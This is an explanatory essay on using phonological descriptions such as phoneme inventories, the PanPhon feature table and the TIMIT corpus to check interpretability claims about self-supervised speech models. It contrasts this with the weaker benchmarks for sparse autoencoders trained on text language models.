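# Phonology as an independent check on what neural networks have learned

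## What do phonologists describe, and what do interpretability researchers claim?

Phonologists study how languages organise speech sounds. They describe which sounds a language uses to tell words apart, where each sound may occur, and how sounds change next to one another. The neighbouring field of phonetics covers the movements of the mouth and the sound waves they produce. Interpretability researchers try to work out what a trained neural network computes, mostly by examining the numbers inside it.

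Interpretability researchers can use phonology to check claims about speech models, which are networks that take recorded speech as input. Suppose a researcher claims that some pattern inside such a network stands for vibration of the vocal folds. Phonologists long ago listed the sounds that have this property, so anyone can compare the claim with their lists. The lists serve as an answer key, meaning a description of a domain that people made independently of the network and can use to judge whether a claim about the network is right.

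### Phones and phonemes

The p in "pit" comes with a small puff of air, which a speaker can feel on a palm held in front of the mouth. The p in "spit" has almost none. Phoneticians call the puff aspiration, and they write the p in "pit" as [pʰ] and the p in "spit" as [p]. The square brackets mark each as a phone, a speech sound as a speaker physically produces it. English speakers seldom notice the difference between these two phones because it doesn't distinguish one word from another. Someone who adds the puff to "spit" sounds odd but has still said "spit", whereas someone who replaces the [pʰ] in "pit" with [b] has said "bit".

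In the introductory linguistics textbook *Language Files*, Dawson, Hernandez and Shain (2022) define a phoneme as a set of speech sounds that speakers perceive as variants of the same sound. These variants are called allophones. For example, the English phoneme /p/, written in slashes, has [p] and [pʰ] among its allophones. The usual evidence that two sounds belong to different phonemes is a minimal pair, which is two words with different meanings whose pronunciations differ in exactly one sound. "Pit" and "bit" are evidence that /p/ and /b/ are different phonemes, as "team" and "teen" are for /m/ and /n/. English has no minimal pair for [p] and [pʰ].

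/pʰ/ and /p/ are separate phonemes in Hindi, though not in English, because [pʰəl] means "fruit" and [pəl] means "moment". Conversely, English contrasts [k] with [ɡ], as in "cot" and "got", but in Kikamba, a Bantu language of Kenya, [ɡ] occurs only right after the nasal [ŋ] and [k] never occurs there, so the two are allophones of one phoneme. A claim that a network has learned phonemes is therefore always about a particular language, since treating [p] and [pʰ] alike is right for English but wrong for Hindi.

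### Inventories, articulation and features

A phonologist's description of a language's sounds has three parts that matter for checking a network. One is the phoneme inventory, the list of the language's phonemes. Inventories vary widely. According to Blevins's encyclopedia entry *Phonology* (2025), Central Rotokas, a language of Papua New Guinea, has six consonants, while Ubykh has 80. The public database PHOIBLE collects 3,020 inventories from 2,186 languages.

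Another part is the articulatory description, which covers how a speaker makes each sound. Phoneticians describe a consonant by whether the vocal folds vibrate (voicing), where the speaker narrows or closes the vocal tract (place), and what kind of obstruction results (manner). For [p], the folds don't vibrate, and the lips close and block the air completely before releasing it. For [m], the lips also close, but the folds vibrate and air escapes through the nose. Vowels involve no such obstruction, so phoneticians describe them by how high the tongue is, how far back it sits, and whether the lips are rounded. The [i] in "see" is high, front and unrounded. The [u] in "boot" is high, back and rounded, at least in textbook English.

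Phonologists restate much of this in terms of distinctive features, which are separate properties, most of them with two values, that distinguish a language's sounds. According to Blevins, most phonologists assume that 25 to 35 features are enough for all the contrasts in the world's languages. Central Rotokas needs only three for its consonants /p t k b d g/: voice, labial (made with the lips) and coronal (made with the tip or blade of the tongue). Nasality doesn't distinguish these consonants, and speakers may pronounce /b/ as [b] or [m], whereas in English that difference separates "bat" from "mat".

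Grouping sounds by shared properties is an old practice. Pāṇini's Sanskrit grammar, from around 350 BCE, listed classes of sounds and gave pronunciation rules that applied to them. The modern theory developed in three steps during the twentieth century.

Nikolai Trubetzkoy, a leader of the Prague School of linguists between the world wars, studied phonemes through the oppositions between them. He noticed that many oppositions recur across different pairs of phonemes. For example, in a language with all four sounds, /p/ differs from /b/ in the same way that /t/ differs from /d/.

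In 1952, Roman Jakobson, Gunnar Fant and Morris Halle turned recurring oppositions of this kind into a short list of two-valued features. They meant the list to work for every language and defined the features largely by their acoustic effects.

In *The Sound Pattern of English* (1968), Noam Chomsky and Halle instead defined most features by what the mouth does. They wrote the sound rules of English as operations on features and proposed that the features are innate. Later surveys of languages have cast doubt on that proposal, and phonologists now work with several rival feature systems.

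### A feature table

Interpretability researchers who work on speech mostly take their features from *PanPhon*, a public table in which Mortensen, Littell and colleagues (2016) gave 5,395 phonetic symbols values on 21 features. They defined each feature by a question, such as whether the vocal folds vibrate during the sound (voice) or whether air flows through the nose (nasal). The value is + for yes, − for no, and 0 where the feature does not apply. For example, [p] has a 0 for "distributed", which describes the shape of a constriction made with the front of the tongue. A recent release, *panphon 0.22.2* (Mortensen, 2025), has 22 features; the extra one is for clicks.

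Six consonants and four features are enough to show how such a table works:

| Phone | voice | labial | coronal | nasal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [p] | − | + | − | − |
| [b] | + | + | − | − |
| [t] | − | − | + | − |
| [d] | + | − | + | − |
| [m] | + | + | − | + |
| [n] | + | − | + | + |

Only [m] and [n] have the value + in the nasal column. English speakers nasalise a vowel that comes before either sound, as in "team" and "mean", but not in "seat" and "deed". A set of sounds that share features and take part together in a sound pattern is a natural class. [p] and [t], which have the value − in the voice column, belong to another. Together with [k], which the table leaves out, they are the stops that English speakers aspirate at the start of a word, as in "top" and "kit", but not after s, as in "stop" and "skit". By contrast, [p] and [n] differ in all four columns, so no combination of these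 values covers both without also covering the other four sounds.

We can also subtract one row from another if we write + as 1 and − as −1. Subtracting the row for [p] from the row for [b] gives 2 for voice and 0 everywhere else. Subtracting [t] from [d] gives the same result, which expresses Trubetzkoy's recurring opposition in numbers.

Since PanPhon describes phones, it also records differences that do not matter in English. Its entries for the plain and the aspirated p agree on 20 features and differ on one, "spread glottis", which is + when the vocal folds are held apart.

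### Attaching the labels to audio

To check a network whose input is sound, researchers need both a table of symbols and a record of which stretch of each recording contains which phone. Speech collections that include this record are called time-aligned corpora, and the best known is TIMIT. *TIMIT Acoustic-Phonetic Continuous Speech Corpus* (Garofolo, Lamel and colleagues, 1993) contains about five hours of English from 630 speakers of eight American dialects, each reading ten sentences.

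A TIMIT recording consists of 16,000 measurements, or samples, per second. The accompanying phonetic file has one line for each stretch of sound, with its start sample, its end sample and a label. NIST's *The DARPA TIMIT Acoustic-Phonetic Continuous Speech Corpus (TIMIT)*, the corpus documentation, prints the file for one woman's reading of the sentence "She had your dark suit in greasy wash water all year". The word "dark" takes up six lines, shown here with durations worked out from the sample numbers:

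| Start | End | Label | What it marks | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17503 | 18540 | dcl | closure of [d] | 65 ms |
| 18540 | 18950 | d | release of [d] | 26 ms |
| 18950 | 21053 | aa | vowel | 131 ms |
| 21053 | 22200 | r | [r] | 72 ms |
| 22200 | 22740 | kcl | closure of [k] | 34 ms |
| 22740 | 23360 | k | release of [k] | 39 ms |

Zue and Seneff (1988) explain in *Transcription and Alignment of the TIMIT Database* where these lines came from. A transcriber listened to the sentence and typed a sequence of labels. A program then aligned the labels with the waveform, and experienced phoneticians corrected the boundaries by hand. The transcribers tried to label what they heard and saw, not what they expected, so if a speaker said "imput" for "input", they wrote an m. Where the sound was ambiguous, they defaulted to the phoneme.

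The labels therefore fall between phones and phonemes. In the sentence above, the t of "water" is labeled dx, for the quick tap of the tongue that Americans use there. But TIMIT has a single label for the release of every p, with or without aspiration. To test whether a network separates [p] from [pʰ], a researcher would first have to add that distinction to the labels, for instance by sorting the p's by whether an s comes before them.

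Once every TIMIT label has a matching phonetic symbol, PanPhon supplies the feature values, so each stretch of audio is labeled with a row of pluses and minuses. The same procedure works for languages other than English, including the 95 in VoxAngeles, a corpus of single-word recordings that also has phone boundaries.

### What is inside a speech model

The networks are mostly self-supervised speech models, which learn from large amounts of unlabeled audio. Three of the most widely studied are wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM. In training, the network has to fill in hidden stretches of a recording from the sound around them, without a list of phonemes or a table of features.

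Each of these models first turns the waveform into a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers), one for every 320 samples, or 20 milliseconds of sound. The vowel of "dark" in the table above spans six or seven vectors. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes a new sequence of vectors from the previous one and can draw on the sound before and after. The vector for a given moment at a given layer is the network's representation of that moment at that layer. To get a single vector for a whole phone, researchers average the vectors within its boundaries or take the middle one.

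A representation with a thousand numbers is a point in a space of a thousand dimensions, and much of interpretability concerns directions in that space. Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *[b] = [d] - [t] + [p]*, compute a direction for voicing as follows. They average the representations of all voiced consonants, average those of all voiceless consonants, and subtract:

v = mean(voiced consonants) − mean(voiceless consonants)

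The result v is a vector that points from the average voiceless consonant to the average voiced one. PanPhon determines which consonants go into which average. *Phone Segmentation and Recognition through Phonological Activation Mapping* (2026) instead uses two vectors per feature, one for the value + and one for the value −.

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict a label from representations. For voicing, it might multiply each number r₁, r₂, … in the representation by a weight, add up the products, and answer "voiced" if the total exceeds some threshold:

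w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … > threshold

The researcher adjusts the probe's weights using some speakers' recordings and counts its correct answers on other speakers. The network does not change. Probes take little compute to train, so researchers often train one per layer and compare the results. In *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces*, Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026) summarize earlier probing work and report that later layers predict the identity of phones better than the model's first stage does.

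With a probe, the researcher decides in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, starts without labels. It is a second network, trained to rewrite each representation r as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary that it learns along the way:

r ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Here the d's are the dictionary's directions and the a's are the amounts of each. The training penalises both poor reconstruction and the use of many directions at once, so nearly all the a's are zero at any one moment of speech. Each entry in the dictionary is called a latent. After training, the researcher looks at which sounds activate a latent and names it. Suppose one latent is active during [m], [n] and [ŋ] and almost never otherwise. The researcher would naturally name it "nasality", and can check that name against the nasal column of PanPhon. The SAE might equally have learned one latent for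 [m], another for [n], and none for nasality.

An intervention is a deliberate change to a representation, made to test whether the output changes as predicted. If v is the direction of voicing, adding it to the representation of a [p] should yield something like a [b]. Choi and colleagues test this by adding λv to every vector within the boundaries of a phone, where λ sets the strength of the change. They turn the altered vectors back into audio with a vocoder, a separate network they trained for the purpose, and measure the acoustic properties of the result.

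### Presence, structure and use

These tools support claims of different strength. The weakest is that some information is *present* in a representation. A probe that predicts voicing for speakers it was not trained on is evidence of this. This is a modest finding, because the information was already in the audio and the network may just have passed it along.

A stronger claim is that the information has a certain *structure*, for example that voicing is one direction which the network reuses for every voiced consonant. A probe can predict voicing perfectly even when this claim is false. Imagine a network that represents each of 44 phones by a list of 44 numbers, with a 1 in that phone's own slot and 0 in all the others. A probe could predict voicing by adding up the slots of the voiced phones. A researcher could also compute a voicing direction by subtracting the average for voiceless phones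 from the average for voiced phones, since any two averages can be subtracted. Yet the network represents the phones as unrelated sounds and has no feature of voicing in any useful sense. If [b] differs from [p] as [d] differs from [t], then [d] − [t] + [p] should come out close to [b]. In this network, the result is not close to [b], because it has a 1 in the slots for [d] and [p], a −1 in the slot for [t], and a 0 in the slot for [b].

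Choi and colleagues apply this test to real models. They select every set of four phones whose PanPhon rows satisfy the equation, which gives 236 sets from the TIMIT corpus. The feature table therefore determines which sums should work before anyone looks at the network.

The strongest claim is that the network *uses* the information, meaning that its own output depends on it. A representation can contain voicing in an orderly form even if later layers do not use it. In the vocoder experiment, the audio comes from a network that the researchers trained separately to turn representations into sound. The experiment can therefore show that the voicing direction carries voicing in a form that another network can decode, but not that the original network uses it. To support a claim about use, the change has to affect what the original network computes next. For example, one might add the voicing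 vector to a speech recogniser's representation of the first consonant of "pit" and check whether the recogniser then writes "bit". One would also want to check that a random vector of the same length does not have the same effect.

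## Why use phonology to check claims about a network?

The argument for using phonology as an answer key has five premises:

1. Linguists described the sounds of languages before the network existed, and for purposes of their own.
2. Their description is finite, so a researcher can list all of it.
3. It is compositional. It builds sounds out of shared features, and so predicts how sounds relate to one another as well as what to call them.
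4. It ties these abstract units to things that people can measure in the sound wave and in the mouth.
5. It covers many languages, so a researcher can test a claim on sounds that the network never heard in training.

Conclusion: a researcher can mark a claim about a speech network right or wrong without relying on a personal sense of what looks plausible.

Some researchers have argued for parts of this, while others simply act on it.

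### What each premise requires

The early date matters because it is easy to find a name for a pattern after seeing it. Suppose an SAE latent is active during [m], [l] and [w]. One researcher might call it a noisy detector of nasality, and another a detector of sonorants, the class of sounds in which air flows freely. PanPhon marks [n] as both nasal and sonorant, so if the latent is inactive during [n], both names are wrong. The forum post *Your Causal Variables Are Irreducibly Subjective* makes the general point that someone has to define the variables before anyone can test what causes what inside a network, and that defining them is subjective. Mortensen and colleagues defined PanPhon's variables in 2016, four years before wav2vec 2.0 came out. The advantage disappears if a researcher tries several feature tables and reports only the one that fits best.

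Because the list of phonemes is finite, a researcher can also count what a claim misses. Alishahi, Barking and Chrupała (2017), in *Encoding of phonology in a recurrent neural model of grounded speech*, use an inventory of American English with 24 consonants, so a claim about consonants can be checked against all of them. Nobody has a comparable list of the ideas that might turn up in ordinary text. With a finite list, a researcher can also calculate how well blind guessing would do. In Alishahi and colleagues' data, always guessing the most common phoneme is wrong 89% of the time. Both checks require dividing speech into phonemes, and because speakers leave no gaps between them, Alishahi and colleagues used a program to find the boundaries.

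A list of 24 consonant labels would only let us test whether the network tells the sounds apart, while features allow many more kinds of test. There are about 16.8 million ways (2²⁴) to divide 24 consonants into those that activate a latent and those that don't. A single + or − value in a table of 21 features can pick out at most 42 of these groups. A latent that matches one of the 42 has passed a demanding test, though it is less demanding than it would be if every grouping were equally likely, because sounds that share a feature often sound alike and a network might group them for that reason alone. The premise also requires a feature to be the same property wherever it occurs, as the test with [d] − [t] + [p] assumes.

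The link between phonemes and measurement is not obvious, because a phoneme has no fixed acoustic pattern. Alishahi and colleagues recall a 1967 experiment by Liberman and colleagues on the /d/ of /di/ and /du/. Listeners easily heard a difference between the two d's in isolation, but heard the same sound in the full syllables. In another 1967 experiment, Lisker and Abramson made a series of syllables running from /ba/ to /pa/ by varying the voice onset time, which is the delay between the opening of the lips and the start of vocal-fold vibration. Listeners heard /b/ when the delay was under 25 milliseconds and /p/ when it was longer, with no ambiguous range in between. So although the categories are perceptual, anyone can measure where the boundary between them falls.

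Choi and colleagues rely on links of this kind in their vocoder experiment. For each feature, they state whether an acoustic measurement should rise or fall as they strengthen the feature. A higher vowel should have a lower first formant (the lowest resonance of the vocal tract), and a more strident consonant, such as [s], should have its energy at higher frequencies. They can therefore check the resynthesised audio without depending on a transcriber's ear. They selected eight features that they could measure directly, out of the 19 in their arithmetic test, so the premise is better supported for some features than for others.

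Choi and colleagues study three models trained only on English recordings. They also test the models on other languages, using 468 sets of four phones from VoxAngeles, of which 316 (68%) contain at least one phone missing from the English set. PanPhon predicts the sums for these sets too, and a model cannot get them right by memorising the unfamiliar phone. But this test needs enough recordings of each sound. Choi and colleagues dropped phones that had no PanPhon entry or fewer than 50 occurrences, which cut the VoxAngeles phones from 567 to 57. Phonological description therefore covers far more of the world's sounds than researchers can currently test.

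### Who has made the argument?

In *Generative Adversarial Phonology* (2020), Gašper Beguš, a linguist at Berkeley, proposed that patterns in speech that linguists already understand well can help researchers interpret how networks learn representations. He trained a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces audio and a second learns to distinguish it from real recordings, on the English aspiration pattern of "pit" and "spit".

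He went further in a preprint that September, *Local and non-local dependency learning and emergence of rule-like representations in speech*, which calls phonetic and phonological data "uniquely appropriate for probing what deep convolutional networks can and cannot learn". The journal version (Beguš 2022) keeps the sentence unchanged. He gives two main reasons. First, phoneticians have studied the physical signal for over a century, and phonologists have studied the discrete units for about as long, so both are well understood. Second, a network that learns from raw audio receives a continuous signal and has to find the discrete units for itself. He notes that most interpretability work deals with images or with syntax and meaning, and that syntax and meaning "lack a continuous component". A language model receives its text already divided into pieces.

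He was addressing an old dispute in cognitive science over whether rule-like behaviour requires built-in symbols and rules, or can emerge in a network without them. Speech suits that question because the network starts from a signal without symbols. His aim was somewhat different from checking interpretability claims, but his reasons do support the premises about an existing description and about measurement. "Uniquely" is harder to defend, because music, for instance, also has a continuous signal and a long tradition of describing it in discrete units.

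*Interpreting intermediate convolutional layers of generative CNNs trained on waveforms* (Beguš and Zhou, 2021) contains the most explicit proposal to do interpretability on speech. Beguš and Zhou list several advantages of speech over images, including the long study of phonetics and phonology and the fact that sound patterns have known levels of difficulty. To get aspiration right in "pit" and "spit", a network only needs to register whether an [s] comes before the [p]. Reduplication, which many languages use, is harder because the network has to copy part of the word, turning [para] into [papara], [tara] into [tatara], and [mura] into [mumura]. A researcher can therefore test how difficult a pattern a network can learn. Beguš and Zhou add that data on how people learn and process speech are easy to collect, so researchers can compare networks with children, with adults in experiments,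 and with recordings of brain activity.

Alishahi and colleagues had already chosen phonology as a domain for studying neural representations. They also warned that any single experiment may mislead, because its result depends on the analyst's choices. In *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Salhan and Voudouris extend the idea to language models and argue that linguistic rules can supply falsifiable hypotheses about them. These papers at most imply that interpretability researchers in general should start with phonemes because they are a simple case.

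Researchers were checking networks against phonology long before anyone argued for doing so. The thesis *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?* (2025) traces the practice to 1988, when Elman and Zipser trained a network with six hidden units on nine kinds of syllable and looked for units that responded to particular phones. According to the thesis, researchers still explore phonetic properties more than any others in speech networks. Many of them use phonology as the standard without arguing for it. *AudioSAE* (2026), for example, scores SAE latents against phoneme labels, which it calls "ground-truth". Others study audio for unrelated reasons. In the forum post *Interpreting OpenAI's Whisper*, EllenaR examined a speech recogniser because most interpretability work had dealt with text and images.

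### Examining a network and examining a method

Researchers use known phonology to examine either a network or the method they use to study it. To examine the network, they trust the method and ask what the network has learned. They examine the method by assuming that the network has learned the phonological structure and checking whether the method finds it.

Alishahi and colleagues studied a network that had learned to match spoken captions to pictures. They trained a probe to identify phonemes at each layer. The probe was most accurate at the first two of the five recurrent layers, which process the sound step by step, and less accurate after that. They inferred that the lower recurrent layers specialise in information about phonemes. This conclusion depends on the assumption that a probe's accuracy reflects what the network has learned.

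Three years later, two of the same researchers examined the method. In *Analyzing analytical methods*, Chrupała, Higy and Alishahi (2020) compared three trained speech models with untrained copies that had random weights. They reasoned that training should change how a model encodes phonemes, so a good method should give clearly different scores to the trained and untrained versions. One method tested whether two moments of speech have more similar vectors when they belong to the same phoneme. Its scores were low for every model, trained or not. They blamed the method and suggested that the correlation they used may behave badly when pairs with the same phoneme are rare.

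They found a problem with probes too. In the two recurrent models, a probe applied to one moment at a time scored almost as well on the untrained copy as on the trained one. They write that if they had used only this probe, they would have concluded that training has little effect on how such models encode phonology. Other methods showed a large effect. The 2017 study had used a similar probe on a recurrent network, without an untrained copy for comparison.

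The same result therefore leads to different conclusions, depending on what the researcher takes for granted:

| Purpose | Result matches the description | Result does not match |
|---|---|---|
| Examining a network (method trusted) | The network has learned the structure | The network lacks the structure or has learned a different one |
| Examining a method (network trusted) | The method can find structure that is there | The method misses structure that is there |

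The two purposes call for different networks. To find out what a network learns by itself, researchers should use one that never received phoneme labels, because finding phonemes in a network trained with those labels is no surprise. Labels in training are an advantage when testing whether a method works, since they give a reason to think that the structure is there to find. Beguš, Leban and Gero (2026) apply this second reasoning in *Approaching an unknown communication system by latent space exploration and causal inference*, where they cite earlier results on human speech as verification of a method that they apply to sperm whales.

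Good performance can show that a network distinguishes certain sounds, but it reveals little about how. One speech recogniser studied by Chrupała and colleagues gets only 2.6% of words wrong on clear recordings, so it must somehow separate "pit" from "bit". Li and Zhou (2025), in *CNNs that robustly compute vowel harmony do not explicitly represent phonological tiers*, studied small networks that had learned a toy version of vowel harmony, a pattern in which the vowels of a word must share a feature. Phonologists often explain this pattern with a tier, a separate level of description containing only the vowels. The networks applied the pattern correctly to much longer strings than those in training, yet Li and Zhou found no explicit tier inside them. If researchers had assumed a tier because the networks performed well, they would have penalised an analysis method for correctly finding none.

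It would be circular to trust both the method and the network only because the method found phonemes in the network. At least one of them needs independent evidence.

### Three explanations for a mismatch

A researcher can expect a method's result to match the phonological description only if the network has learned the structure, the method can detect it, and the description is correct. If the two do not match, at least one of these assumptions is false, but the researcher cannot tell which from the mismatch alone.

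Suppose someone adds a voicing direction to the representation of the p in "pit" and the result is nothing like the b in "bit". The network may distinguish the two sounds by aspiration and have no general direction for voicing. Or the method may be at fault, because averaging over the whole consonant blurs the brief moment that carries the difference. The phonological description may also be wrong. PanPhon marks [b] as voiced, but Lisker and Abramson's listeners heard /b/ even when the vocal folds started to vibrate slightly after the lips opened. An English b at the start of a word may therefore have no vibration while the lips are closed. If so, the test failed because PanPhon's value is wrong for this sound, and the network represented it correctly.

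Published interpretations often settle on one explanation when others are possible. *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme* (2025) looked for vowels in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small text-only language model. It found patterns that did not follow the anatomical description of vowels, and it interprets this as a sign that the model has its own vowel system, different from the human one. A method that distorts the model's vowel space could produce the same mismatch.

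*AudioSAE* reports that erasing the spoken letter "A" from a speech model's representations required removing 1,152 SAE latents, about 19% of the total, whereas removing a concept from a text model can take only tens. The paper attributes this to speech models spreading phonetic information over many directions. Another possible explanation is that the SAE split one compact vowel into many pieces.

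A researcher can narrow down the explanations by changing one of the three and keeping the other two fixed. Choi and colleagues' results allow this comparison. On English, the phone sums worked for 94% of the sets in HuBERT and 92% in WavLM. On the other languages, HuBERT fell to 45%, while WavLM reached 93% with the same table and recordings. Errors in the table or the labels should have hurt both models, so they are unlikely to explain most of HuBERT's drop. The method is harder to rule out, because Choi and colleagues score a sum by the angle between vectors and report that other ways of scoring can change which layers look best. HuBERT may generalise poorly to new sounds, or this measure may suit its representations less well than WavLM's.

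## What do open-ended text and other test domains offer instead?

Most interpretability research concerns language models, which learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. These models have no equivalent of PanPhon. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) starts from the problem that a language model's "true features" are unknown, so researchers cannot directly tell how well an SAE has learned them.

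### Why nobody knows a language model's features

Text has no complete list of concepts comparable to a phoneme inventory, and no natural level of detail for describing them. A sentence about a golden retriever is also about a dog and about an animal, and a network might represent any or all of these. Chanin suggests that even the letter L, which we think of as one concept, might be two features in the network, one for the capital and one for the lower-case letter. Researchers also choose how many latents an SAE has before they train it, and having more latents leaves room for finer distinctions. Phonology has levels of detail too, but phonologists have written down the phones, the phonemes, and the rules that connect them.

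As with speech, a researcher or a language model labels a latent only after it is found, choosing a label to fit the passages in which it is most active. Nobody predicted which latents should appear, so a fitting label doesn't confirm a prediction, and nobody notices if a latent is missing.

Researchers do not even agree on what needs a label. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that a network's own neurons are its legible building blocks, in both image and language models. If he is right, researchers could study the neurons directly, without first training an SAE to decompose the network.

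### Substitutes for an answer key

Without an answer key, researchers rely on indirect scores. SAEBench, a public suite that Karvonen and colleagues released in 2025, collects the common ones. Chanin describes how these scores work.

An automated explanation score involves two language models. One reads passages that activate a latent and describes the latent. The other uses the description to predict whether the latent will be active in new passages. The score measures how often the predictions are right, so a latent for commas can score as well as a latent for irony.

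Sparse probing starts from a label that people have given to texts, such as "this is in French". The researcher picks the one or five latents that best predict the label and trains a probe on those alone. High accuracy means that a few of the SAE's latents capture the concept. The original version in SAEBench uses five datasets, and a later version, sae-probes, uses 113.

Other scores depend on removing a concept. For Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR), the researcher trains a probe to recognise, say, doctors from biographies in which every doctor is a man and everyone else is a woman, so the probe can rely on gender alone. The researcher then switches off the latents most associated with gender and measures how much this helps the probe on balanced data. Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) uses one probe per profession. Switching off the latents that matter most for one profession should make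 that probe less accurate without affecting the others. RAVEL tests whether a researcher can change one fact about a named thing without changing others, such as the country a language model gives for a city but not the language it says is spoken there.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, took a different route and built a small answer key for one task. They gave GPT-2 Small, an early language model, sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues had already traced in 2022 how this model finds the answer. It depends on who receives the book, who gives it, and which of the two names comes first. Makelov and colleagues computed a vector for each value of these three attributes, much as Choi and colleagues compute a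 direction for voicing:

u(recipient is Mary) = mean(sentences where Mary receives) − mean(all sentences)

A representation should then be close to the overall average plus three such vectors. To turn Mary into Mike, they subtract one vector, add another, and let the model finish its computation. The edit succeeds if the model predicts the same next word as when they insert the representation from a sentence that contains Mike. This tests the strongest of the three kinds of claim, that the model uses the information.

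Makelov and colleagues used the supervised vectors as a standard for SAEs. Some newer kinds of SAE, trained only on sentences of this form, allowed edits about as accurate as those made with the supervised vectors. An older kind did much worse, and worse still when they trained it on general web text. They also saw SAEs split what seems like one concept into many latents. But the method takes a lot of work for each task, and this one has only three attributes and a fixed sentence pattern.

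### An audit of the substitutes

Chanin checked six of SAEBench's evaluations with three tests, each designed to catch a different fault.

One test measures noise. Chanin ran every evaluation five times on the same SAE, which has about 65,000 latents and was trained on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model. Since only the random seed of the evaluation changed, any difference between runs is noise. From the standard deviation s of the five scores, he worked out how far apart two SAEs must be before a single run of each can tell them apart:

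smallest reliable difference ≈ 3.93 × s

For sae-probes with five latents, the average score was 0.800 and the smallest reliable difference was 0.008. For TPP with 50 latents switched off, the average was 0.094 and the smallest reliable difference was 0.083, so an SAE would need to score nearly twice the average to be reliably better than an average one.

Another test scores SAEs throughout training. A sensible score should rise as an SAE learns and separate good SAEs from worse ones. Chanin trained four SAEs of clearly different designs on 1.5 billion tokens and scored them at 28 points during training. With 500 latents switched off, both SCR and TPP fell as training went on. TPP rose for all four SAEs when he switched off ten or fewer latents and fell for all four at 50 or more. SCR fell for two of the four even at ten, its standard setting.

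Chanin then trained four variants of a single design, three times each with different random seeds, which is closer to what researchers do when they want to know whether a small change helped. Only seven of 34 scores showed a clear difference between the variants, and four of those seven measure how well the SAE reconstructs the representations. The others were two versions of sae-probes and one of the RAVEL scores. Even for the best of these, sae-probes with a single latent, the choice of variant accounted for just 27% of the variation in scores. The rest came from the training seed and from when Chanin took the measurement, though some of the variation over time is real improvement during training. On nine of the 34 scores, each seed produced a different winner. Picking winners at random would give that result three times in eight, so on those scores, someone who trained each variant only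 once would be reporting a winner determined by luck.

Both of these tests can show that a score is unsteady, but a steady score might still measure the wrong thing. For his remaining test Chanin needed SAEs whose quality he could know, and for that he needed representations whose features he could know. These came from Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, who generate artificial representations without any language model. Their standard version has 16,384 features, each a random direction in a space of 768 dimensions. A program chooses which features are active, gives each a strength, and adds them up:

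representation = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + b

Here the d's are the directions, the c's are the strengths, nearly all of which are zero, and b is a constant vector. On average, 34 features are active at once. To imitate how concepts nest, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso arranged 10,880 of the features in 128 trees. A feature in a tree can be active only if its parent is, just as "golden retriever" implies "dog". Siblings are never active together. An SAE receives the sums and has to recover the directions.

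Chanin trained 35 SAEs on this material and ranked them by how closely their latents' directions matched the true ones. He then built versions of three benchmark scores for the artificial data and checked whether they gave a similar ranking. A correlation of +1 means that the two rankings agree completely, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that one reverses the other:

| Score | Latents used or switched off | Correlation with true quality |
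|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (single feature) | 1 / 4 / 16 | +0.70 / +0.76 / +0.49 |
| TPP | 10 / 100 / 500 | −0.03 / +0.46 / +0.60 |
| SCR | 10 / 100 / 500 | +0.65 / −0.15 / −0.64 |

With 500 latents switched off, SCR tended to give worse SAEs higher scores. At its standard setting of ten, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than a perfect dictionary Chanin tested, made from the true directions, although SCR otherwise looks reasonable at that setting. TPP looks good at 500, but its correlation was even higher (+0.71) for features that the SAEs were too small to include, where a sound score should show no relation. Sparse probing did best, but its scores are too close together near the top to be informative. Almost every SAE scored over 99% on single features, while the match with the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

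Chanin advises against using SCR and TPP. He could not check explanation scores or RAVEL against the synthetic key, because the artificial features have no meaning that anyone could put into words. Explanation scores are the measure closest to what interpretability researchers do when they name a latent.

The artificial data also show that SAEs are imperfect even under favourable conditions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso scored each latent by F1, which equals 1 if the latent is active exactly when its feature is. The best SAEs reached about 0.88, while probes trained with the correct labels averaged 0.974. The SAEs that reconstructed the representations best were poor at finding the features, which is a reason not to rely on reconstruction instead, even though it was the steadiest measure in the audit.

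It is uncertain how much this carries over to real models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso assume that every feature is a single direction, and they had to choose the number of features and the strength of the correlations without knowing the right values for a language model. Such choices affect the results. When Chanin repeated his test on three altered versions of the artificial data, the correlation between SCR at its standard setting and true quality ranged from +0.90 to −0.10, though with only five trained SAEs per version. Training choices also affect the results. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that the Matryoshka SAE design recovered the features best, but it came last of four designs in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), which used the same benchmark with other training settings and another measure of similarity.

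### Random networks and repeated runs

If an SAE score reflects what a language model has learned, it should drop when the model has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this on Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the weights with random numbers of similar size, trained SAEs on the resulting networks, and had a language model explain 100 latents from each SAE. In the largest model, the explanation scores for the random and trained versions overlapped. In the smallest, the random versions scored lower than the trained one.

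As a control, Heap and colleagues replaced the trained model's usual vector for each word with a new random vector each time, and the explanation scores fell almost to chance. When each word has a consistent vector, even a random network preserves information about which word it received, so an SAE can find latents for individual words. A description like "active on the word *however*" is then true and predicts the latent's activity well, even though the network has learned nothing about "however". Heap and colleagues also found a difference that the usual explanation score does not detect. Latents from random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth, whereas latents from trained networks became less tied to particular tokens in later layers.

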